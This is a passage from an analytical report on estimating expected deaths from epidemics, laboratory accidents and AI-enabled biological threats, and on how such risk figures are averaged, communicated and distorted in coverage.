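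Righetti drew on both analyses for his estimate of deaths per epidemic. They measure deaths per year, so he converted their figures by assuming that an average epidemic lasts two years. He also considered a 2016 study of twentieth-century influenza pandemics by Fan and colleagues, which implies about 20 million deaths per event. Most of the other distributions average 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, or 0.4 million to 1.1 million when events above 100 million deaths are excluded.

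With the chance of an epidemic fixed at 0.15% a year, the first range gives 1,500 to 6,750 expected deaths a year, the second gives 600 to 1,650, and the influenza study gives 30,000. The 20 deaths from poisonings are a small part of the total in every case.

### Cirillo and Taleb's warning, and a reply

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argue that ordinary averages are a poor guide to epidemic policy. They collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The mean death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The four largest epidemics account for about four fifths of the deaths, and removing the Black Death alone would lower the mean to about 3 million.

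For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated an exponent of 0.62, which would make the mean infinite. They call the phenomenon "apparently infinite-mean" because deaths cannot exceed the world's population. To account for this limit, they rescaled deaths so that the whole population corresponded to infinity, fitted the distribution on that scale, and converted the result back. The resulting mean was 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the data, and 7 million for all epidemics, compared with 4.9 million in the data.

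The exponent stayed below 1 when Cirillo and Taleb altered every death toll by up to 20% or dropped as many as seven epidemics. But the usual 95% range for the exponent is wider than these checks suggest, running from about 0.4 to 1.7, so a finite mean is possible even without a limit on deaths. They accept that more data might point to a finite mean, but expect the average would still be unreliable.

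They conclude that policymakers should not compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents. Last year's road deaths are a good guide to next year's, but a year without a pandemic is little evidence about the next. They note that Dutch engineers built dykes by estimating the highest sea levels, not the average. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, advises against basing decisions on an expected average unless there is a real reason to think a particular case is different.

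This is a strong argument against comparing threats by last year's deaths, but it does not rule out comparing them by expected deaths, which allow for years much worse than any so far. Cirillo and Taleb's own mean of 20.1 million is such an expected value. It is less clear whether anyone can estimate one well enough to use it.

Álvaro Corral, a researcher at the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica in Barcelona, disputed whether epidemic fatality data follow a power law in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020). Distributions with a finite mean, such as a truncated lognormal, also fit the record.

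Corral makes a more general objection in his 2024 paper. He shows that Cirillo and Taleb's conversion assigns a surprisingly high probability to epidemics that kill almost everyone, and he finds no physical reason for this. When he keeps their exponent of 0.62 and changes only the shape of the extreme tail, the mean death toll for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranges from 2.7 million to 29.9 million.

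The historical record cannot show which version is right. Several of the distributions are nearly identical up to a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics would have only about a 1% chance of including one that killed more than that. Corral concludes that it is "pointless" to calculate the mean and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

His results also support reporting the chance of exceeding a given death toll, at least for tolls within the range of past epidemics. By his formulas, roughly a third of epidemics above 200,000 deaths would exceed one million whichever tail he uses, although the means differ by a factor of eleven. A government that must compare the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it prevents still needs a mean, or something like it. It could publish the mean for several caps, as Glennerster and colleagues do for losses, so that readers can see how much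 the mean depends on the cap.

### Whether natural epidemics are a fair guide

These data all describe natural epidemics, and a deliberate one could be larger or smaller. Righetti notes that attackers might settle for what is easiest to make, which would tend to reduce the toll. But they would also be trying to cause harm, so the mildest outcomes should be less common than in nature. He treats natural epidemics as a suitable proxy, despite the survey respondents' doubts about very large deliberate ones.

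Past epidemics may also not reflect current risk. Marani and colleagues deliberately studied epidemics that modern medicine had not cut short. Glennerster and colleagues use recent data for how often epidemics occur, but assume that the proportion of large to small ones has not changed since 1600. If vaccines and hospitals now stop the largest epidemics more often than the small ones, that assumption overstates the share that are large. It could instead understate that share if faster travel helps more epidemics grow large.

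Analysts must also choose between counting deaths and measuring the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, on Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate. The same share of today's population would be about 2.7 billion people, nearly 20 times as many. Cirillo and Taleb find very heavy tails on either scale, but the choice greatly changes estimates of how bad the worst case could be.

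One size distribution is unlikely to suit every threat in a total. Righetti suggests that later work could model more sophisticated attackers as causing deadlier epidemics, which would distinguish states from individuals. Natural epidemics may be a reasonable starting point for small groups using known agents, but they provide much less evidence about agents designed with the help of AI.

### Averages over the worst outcomes

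Analysts can supplement expected deaths with an average over only the worst outcomes, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. At the 1% level, this is the average number of deaths in the worst 1% of possible years. Value at risk, by contrast, is the number of deaths at the boundary of that worst 1%.

In the example with 20 poisonings a year and a 0.15% chance of an epidemic, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.15% with an epidemic and another 0.85% with only the poisonings. The average is

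(0.15% × 2,500,020 + 0.85% × 20) ÷ 1% = 375,020 deaths

The value at risk is only 20 deaths, because epidemics occur in fewer than 1% of years, so the year at the boundary of the worst 1% is an ordinary one. A threat that killed exactly 3,770 people every year would have the same expected deaths as the example, but its average over the worst 1% of years would also be 3,770. The tail average therefore distinguishes between two threats with the same expected deaths.

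The tail average can also reveal a shared cause. For the two threats that each have a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people, the average over the worst 1% of years is 1.01 million deaths if they are unrelated and 2 million if they always occur together. Expected deaths are 20,000 in both cases. Analysts therefore cannot add tail averages as they add expected deaths. They have to calculate the tail average for the combined threats, which requires knowing how the threats are related.

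The choice of level can change the result greatly. In the first example, the average over the worst 0.1% of years is about 2.5 million deaths instead of 375,020. An analyst should fix the level in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results could make a threat look milder or more severe.

Tail averages depend even more than the mean on the largest events, so they do not solve the problem of heavy tails. For the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.8, raising the cap from 10 million to 1 billion deaths triples the mean across all epidemics and raises the average over the worst 1% more than sixfold, from 4.3 million deaths to 27 million. When the mean is infinite, the tail average is infinite too.

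## Whether independent analysts arrive at the same figure

Analysts who started from the same accident records have published risk estimates that differ by a factor of millions, although Kaplan and Garrick claimed that two rational analysts with identical evidence must agree. Forecasters on panels disagree less, but their answers can still differ enough that the choice of averaging method changes the result.

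### Two estimates from the same accident records

The best-documented dispute is about laboratory accidents. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for research that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation for enhanced influenza viruses.

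American reports recorded four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. They assumed the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They multiplied these inputs to get 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from the fatality rate, which varies by a factor of 60, and the chance of starting a pandemic, which varies by a factor of 12.

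Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led some of the research in question. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he used the same American reports but adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory. He called the risk negligible, concluding that an infection there would occur less than once in a million years, and an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

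Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the yearly chance of a pandemic is about 40 million times Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an infection that spreads. The table shows how much each change Fouchier made contributes to this gap.

| Fouchier's change | Factor by which it lowers the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (fewer than one, instead of four) | 4 | Accident reports |
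| Counts risk per person, for 10 people instead of an average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | Accident reports and his own staffing |
| Better equipment, training and staffing | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Vaccine assumed 65% effective |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Drugs assumed 80% effective |
| An infected worker gives off less virus | 100 | Judgement, citing studies of vaccines and drugs |
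| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| The virus spreads less easily between people | 2 | Judgement, citing animal studies |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, together account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

Fouchier also thought that Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection and fatality rates were unrealistic, but even with their highest death toll, his probabilities give at most about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

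### What the replies settled

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection promptly. They also suspected double counting, because many workers in the accident reports already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

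Lipsitch and Inglesby also corrected Fouchier's statistics. If no infections occur in n laboratory-years, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from zero to about 3 ÷ n, not 1 ÷ n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had started with. The true limit must be higher, since only some of those laboratories worked with viruses at the relevant level of containment.

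Their most damaging objection concerns failures that defeat several precautions at once. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. Precautions in the original laboratory do not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. Quarantine also fails if nobody notices the infection. If quarantine cut spread a hundredfold when infections were noticed, but a tenth of infections went unnoticed, it would reduce spread only about ninefold on average.

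Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used Fouchier's probability of infection, one in a million per laboratory-year, but kept more pessimistic values for everything else. He assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did. The result is 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year (0.000001 × 0.1 × 140 million), or about 4,200 for 30 laboratories over ten years.

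Fouchier objected in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015) that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories as of 2017, which is between Fouchier's count and Klotz's 30. The number of laboratories changes the 4,200 but not the 14 deaths, because Klotz multiplied by 30 and then divided by 30. The important disagreement is over the chance of spread, which Fouchier put at about 1 in 100,000. That would reduce the 14 deaths to 0.0014.

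Klotz (2015), in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, complained that Fouchier had never addressed his calculation of deaths. The complaint is not quite fair, because Fouchier had rejected two of the calculation's inputs, though he offered no death toll of his own. Fouchier had also agreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not available for every virus under study, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

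Fouchier's figure is probably far too low, because it multiplies the effects of his precautions together as if they always failed independently. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure may be too high for his laboratory, since some of his precautions must help. The two sides were also partly answering different questions, since Lipsitch and Inglesby considered high-containment laboratories in general and Fouchier considered a single well-equipped one. If nine laboratories had Fouchier's chance of infection and a tenth had the ordinary 0.2%, the average would be about 0.02%, which is 200 times his figure. The risk that matters for funding the whole field therefore comes mostly from its least careful laboratories.

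Some of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), notes that Fouchier considered the CDC incidents irrelevant because they had infected nobody, while his critics saw them as proof that safety procedures fail. Rozell also found the estimates hard to compare because some were per laboratory and others per worker. Lipsitch and Inglesby had published a second estimate, based on different accident records, of 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year. At a December 2014 meeting, Fouchier responded to their calculations by saying he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

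### Why Gryphon Scientific relied on relative risk

Each side's estimate supported the policy it favoured. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a quantitative assessment by people without a personal stake, and the US National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to produce one. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

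Two members of Gryphon's team, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* why it had not settled the matter. The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, they write, but missing data forced them to report relative risk instead. Human error dominated their model. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source that had measured human error in biological laboratories, so they had to borrow error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

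Relative risk avoids this problem when the unknown quantity affects both sides of a comparison equally. Suppose serious errors occur between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years. One kind of research leads to a pandemic after 1 in 1,000 such errors, and another after 1 in 5,000. The yearly risk from the first kind could be from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, but it is five times the risk from the second whatever the error rate. The comparison fails if the two kinds of research take place in laboratories with different error rates.

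Like DHS's relative ranking of biological agents, the ratio cannot show whether either kind of research is safe enough. Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge this limitation and recall that, without absolute numbers, arguments about the acceptable level of risk went unresolved and distracted people from the policy questions. They wanted better data so that others could eventually estimate absolute risk and compare it with risks in other industries.

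Deliberate misuse was even harder to estimate. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research Progress Update*, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) planned a quantitative assessment of accidents but only a "semi-quantitative" one of deliberate acts. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the same controversy, similarly says that accident records provide some basis for numbers, but that the actions of malicious people are much less predictable. Estimates of AI-enabled biological threats mostly concern deliberate misuse.

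Millett and Snyder-Beattie still cite Gryphon's report for an absolute figure, a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States causes a pandemic. They double it to include deliberate misuse, because Gryphon judged the two risks about equally serious. They then multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, and get a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The combined factor of eight is a reasonable guess, but a reader who sees only the final range could easily mistake it for Gryphon's finding.

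### Forecasting a trial and forecasting an epidemic

Nobody can check these estimates against pandemics caused by laboratories, because there are too few. Researchers can instead ask forecasters to predict results that will soon be known. Before the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about it. The table gives median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks, as reported by Parry and colleagues, and the ratio between them.

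| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so the result is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

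The ranking also depends on the unit. The virologists greatly overestimated novices, but their medians imply that AI would increase the success rate by only a third, which is closer to what happened than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. As with Righetti's reviewers, this comparison is rough because it divides one median by another.

Respondents also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered accidents as well as attacks. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

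Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer AI systems. The median risk forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. The fivefold uplift in the first case little more than doubled the forecast risk, which makes sense if most of the present risk comes from accidents, states and skilled groups, none of which depend on novices. The medians roughly fit a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each additional percentage point of novices who succeed. On that line, novices account for only about a third of the risk when 5% of them succeed.

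Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 respondents who had been most accurate across 12 questions about the trial. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% at first and 0.10% after the results. Their accuracy about the trial does not show that the lower figure is better, because the trial did not test whether they could judge attackers' intentions, the spread of a disease or the rate of laboratory accidents.

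The forecasters who had judged the trial accurately also disagreed with one another about the outbreak risk. A quarter of them put it at 0.01% or less, and another quarter put it at 0.725% or more, which is over 70 times higher. Most of the disagreement about outbreaks therefore probably comes from something other than differing views of novices' laboratory skill.

### Three ways to average the same forecasts

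In the initial survey, the 25th percentile of the outbreak forecasts was 0.005%, the median was 0.3% and the 75th percentile was 1%. Suppose three forecasters had given these answers. Their arithmetic mean is 0.44%, and their geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is 0.11%. If an outbreak killed a million people on average, the expected deaths per year would be about 4,400 using the arithmetic mean, 3,000 using the median and 1,100 using the geometric mean.

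The three averages also respond differently to an extreme answer.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.44% | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.0005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.43% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.25% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes if the least worried forecaster says 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, but the most worried forecaster can raise it a great deal. A tenfold change in any one answer, up or down, moves the geometric mean by the same factor, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from careless answers but also discards whatever the extreme forecasters know.

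The right way to average the forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them has the right model and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is appropriate, because the overall chance of an outbreak is then the average of the three chances. If all three are estimating the same figure and are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the geometric mean is a better guess. There is seldom enough evidence about rare epidemics to tell which situation applies. An analyst who reports expected deaths has a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean, but should publish the individual forecasts so that readers can try other averages.

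The three published quartiles only summarize the 77 initial answers. They imply that the arithmetic mean of those answers was at least about 0.33%, which is above the median. They put no useful upper limit on the mean, because a single answer of 50% would add 0.65 percentage points to it.

### Anchoring and shared sources

Averaging forecasts works best when forecasters make separate mistakes, because some of the errors then cancel. The errors may not cancel if the forecasters use the same sources or have seen the same figure. If the errors of 77 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the arithmetic mean of their forecasts is only about as reliable as the mean of two independent forecasts.

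People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Righetti's reviewers, for example, read his estimates before giving their own. In the follow-up survey about the novice trial, respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and the middle half of their answers covered a notably narrower range. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus. Some of it may reflect learning, but consensus also grows when people move toward the group's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The first round is better evidence of how much the respondents disagreed, and the institute was right to record it separately.

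The median in the institute's July 2025 survey was also 0.3% for a similar event. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same organisation ran both surveys, and anyone who had read the first report would have known its figure. The same estimate from two independent teams would be stronger evidence.

Errors can also pass from one publication to the next. Lipsitch and Inglesby state that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. But their lowest inputs give about 17 million deaths (24% × 7 billion × 1%), and their estimate of 2,000 expected deaths is consistent with 17 million, not 2 million. The 2 million figure appears to be a slip that did not affect the final result. Rozell repeated it in his review, and the ethical analysis then quoted Rozell. A reader who found "2 million" in all three might think three sources had confirmed it.

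### The Lugar survey as a check on past forecasts

Older surveys give some idea of how well experts have forecast biological attacks. *The Lugar Survey On Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005) reports the opinions of 85 specialists on weapons of mass destruction. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 people whose views he respected. Among other things, he asked them to estimate the chance of a major biological terrorist attack that "inflicts numerous fatalities".

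| Period | Median | Arithmetic mean | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 10% | 19.7% | 0–89% |
| Next 10 years | 20% | 32.6% | 0–100% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-examined the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. None of the nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks the survey had asked about had occurred by then.

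The absence of an attack proves wrong anyone who answered 100%, but it is weaker evidence against the group's average. If the ten-year chance of a biological attack was 32.6%, there was still a 67% chance that none would happen. That outcome was only about 1.5 times as likely under a forecast of 1% as under the group's average. Counting all four kinds of attack makes the test a little stronger. Lugar suggested that the combined risk over ten years might be as high as 70%, which would leave a 30% chance of no attack. The survey gives some reason to suspect that the specialists overestimated the danger, but it cannot show by how much.

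The specialists may also have been a poor sample. Lugar wanted to draw attention to the spread of such weapons, and he warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He included people from the political left and right, but chose them for their standing in national security. Few people are expert in all four kinds of weapon, yet most respondents answered nearly every question, even though they could skip questions. The question about biological attacks also left "major" and "numerous" undefined, so two people who gave different percentages may have had different events in mind.

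Booker and colleagues found that most later documents cited the results without Lugar's warning. An online appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes one that used the averages to discuss how much to spend on defence. That document describes the 29.2% average for a nuclear attack within ten years as the chance of an attack on the United States, but Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

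## How people understand and use a single risk figure

Risk figures can lose their context when people quote them, as the averages from Lugar's survey did. Psychologists have tested how people respond to uncertain numbers, but the experiments described here covered topics such as unemployment, climate change and medicine, and none concerned AI or biological weapons.

### Whether a range costs trust

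Scientists and officials often assume that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average scores, and higher scores mean more uncertainty or more trust.

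| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and adding the sentence lowered it by 0.55. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw only the estimate. The average person who saw the sentence trusted it about as much as someone at the 29th percentile. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

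The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty. Adding the word "estimated" did not make the number seem less certain. A range alone lowered trust in the number, but a range with a central value did not lower it significantly. The fourth experiment, on a national British sample, used migration figures because opinion on migration is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but responded to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

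On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Those who also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain but did not trust it less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later found similar results for COVID-19 statistics, including forecasts (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021).

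These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range, but they come from ranges far narrower than those for biological threats. In the unemployment and migration articles, the upper end of the widest range was about 13 times the lower end, compared with about 250 times in Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths with AI. People might trust a number less if they learned it was that uncertain.

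Readers might also fail to notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide. An author may therefore need to say outright that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

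### Words, denominators and very small probabilities

Many official reports describe probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as one below 1%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers what probabilities such phrases conveyed. The answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when people could consult the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought the answers closer to the official meaning. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

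Phrases such as "very unlikely" would be too coarse for rare epidemics even if everyone understood them. If the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, it would still be "very unlikely". Company warnings are often even vaguer. In 2025, as Righetti notes, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create biological threats. Readers cannot tell from this how many novices would succeed or how likely an attack would be.

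People can misjudge a risk because of how the number is written. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group. In a 2000 study by Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, 41% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so.

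An author who compares two risks should use the same format and denominator for both. If 0.3% and 1.5% are written as "1 in 333" and "1 in 67", the reader has to divide to compare them. "3 in 1,000" and "15 in 1,000" are easier to compare, though they may sound more alarming than the percentages.

Very small probabilities are even harder to understand. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about the risk of a fatal accident at a chemical plant. Separate groups shown a chance of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million were about equally concerned. People could tell such risks apart only when they had detailed comparisons with more familiar ones. A single exceedance probability printed without a comparison may therefore mean little to most readers, even if it is accurate.

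### Large death tolls

Slovic and other researchers have also argued that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They appeared to respond to the share of people saved as well as the number. For the same reason, "halves the risk" might persuade people more than "prevents 50 expected deaths a year", even when both describe the same safeguard.

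A related claim is that people give more to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry child and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of people. But Maier, Wong and Feldman found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 participants. Their failure to replicate it doesn't refute the refugee camp result, which doesn't depend on identified victims, but it is a reason for caution about how strongly the presentation of a death toll affects people.

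This evidence does not show that experts and officials would make the same errors if they had a written analysis and time to study it, though the clinicians' answers suggest that professional experience does not always prevent such errors.

### How "0.3% to 1.5%" reached the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its July 2025 survey gives the death toll and the year in its opening paragraph. The key findings that follow give the medians, 0.3% and 1.5%, without repeating the death toll or the year. The interval around each median appears only in a chart.

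Under its headline about pandemics becoming five times more likely, TIME gives both percentages and the condition for the higher one, and warns that forecasting rare events is difficult. But it omits the death toll, the year and the interval, and changes "epidemic" to "pandemic". The print version, *In the Loop* (2025), also opens by saying that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. The survey compared two forecasts for 2028, one of which assumed that AI had passed the test; it did not measure a change over the previous year.

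The headline also omits "human-caused", which greatly changes the claim. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that a natural epidemic as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of occurring each year. Adding the survey's figures to this gives roughly 1.3% at the baseline and 2.5% with the AI capability, so the chance of a pandemic from any cause would roughly double. Including smaller natural epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths would make the relative increase smaller still.

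The article makes a similar mistake when it says that safeguards could lower the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic" to 0.4%. The 0.4% covers every human-caused epidemic above the death-toll threshold, including those that would happen without AI. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline leaves about 0.1 percentage points attributable to AI.

Summaries for specialist readers were fuller. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* and GovAI's summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's paper both keep the death toll and the condition.

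Journalists sometimes include the definition behind a risk figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a 2026 survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Its second sentence defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A reader who remembered only the million deaths would greatly overestimate the harm the experts were assessing.

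Other coverage gives no figure. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, from August 2026, reports that experts hotly debate the size of the risk. It quotes Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 coordinator, who asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in making a biological weapon within five years. The question implies that success is likely but gives readers no probability to check. A yearly chance of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and a yearly chance of 1.5% comes to about 7%, although these figures are for very large epidemics and not for every successful weapon.

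### How the 12,000 deaths changed

Righetti's own publications already left out some of the figure's context. His abstract gives the 12,000 additional deaths and the rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic, but omits the definition of an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths and shows the intervals only in a chart.

The table compares the short versions of the two results.

| Version | Size of event | Condition | Uncertainty |
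|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's summary | More than 100,000 deaths | Kept, and described as met | Interval in a chart |
| TIME's article | Not given | Kept, and described as met | General caution, no interval |
| Righetti's abstract | Not given | Hypothetical trial results | Interval in a chart |
| GovAI's web page for Righetti's report | Not given | Hypothetical trial results | "High uncertainty", no interval |

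The web page, which gives the different figure of about 10,000 deaths, also changes the condition slightly. It refers to science and technology undergraduates, while the report considers people who already have degrees. The page does not mention that the estimate assumes no new safeguards.

Someone could mislead readers by accurately quoting either of two passages in the full report's conclusion. One presents the total of 14,000 deaths as the increase and gives its interval as 1,000 to 250,000 instead of 1,200 to 305,000. The other describes an "additional" rise of about one percentage point in the chance of an epidemic in the scenario with deadlier epidemics, but in the results the chance rises from 1.05% to 1.3%, only a quarter of a point.

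In policy research, Anterola and colleagues list Righetti's report in their references but do not use its estimates of attempts or deaths in their own formula for biology. This avoids treating his figure as settled, but it also gives readers no estimate to criticise.

All four short versions preserved the condition better than the interval or the size of the event, possibly because the condition is in the same sentence as the percentages and the other details are elsewhere. Four cases are too few to establish this, but repeating the definition next to the number takes only a few words.

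### Whether to publish one figure

Supporters of a single figure argue that busy officials will remember one number at most. A range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year gives a minister no obvious course of action. It may also encourage selective use, since an advocate of strict rules can quote "up to 305,000 deaths a year" and an opponent can quote "perhaps as few as 1,200".

Some evidence supports this concern. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's existing beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected which values within a range they considered most likely. They also cite earlier studies in which some people took a range as a sign of honesty and others took it as a sign of incompetence, and a paper arguing that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good.

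Those who favour ranges reply that hiding the uncertainty can damage trust later. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that uncertain estimates often "get reported as absolutes" and that people may react badly if they feel misled. A single figure does not prevent selective use either. Righetti's publications include figures of 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 deaths, and someone could quote any one of them without a range, or quote the survey's fivefold increase instead.

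For some decisions, the range makes no difference. Suppose a safeguard would halve the deaths in Righetti's AI scenario at a cost of $2 billion a year. At his value of $8.75 million per death, even the lower end of the interval implies a benefit of about $5 billion, so a minister who saw only the central figure would make the same choice as one who saw the whole range. But if the safeguard cost $50 billion, the lower end would imply rejecting it and the upper end would imply adopting it. Giving only the central figure would then hide the main reason for disagreement.

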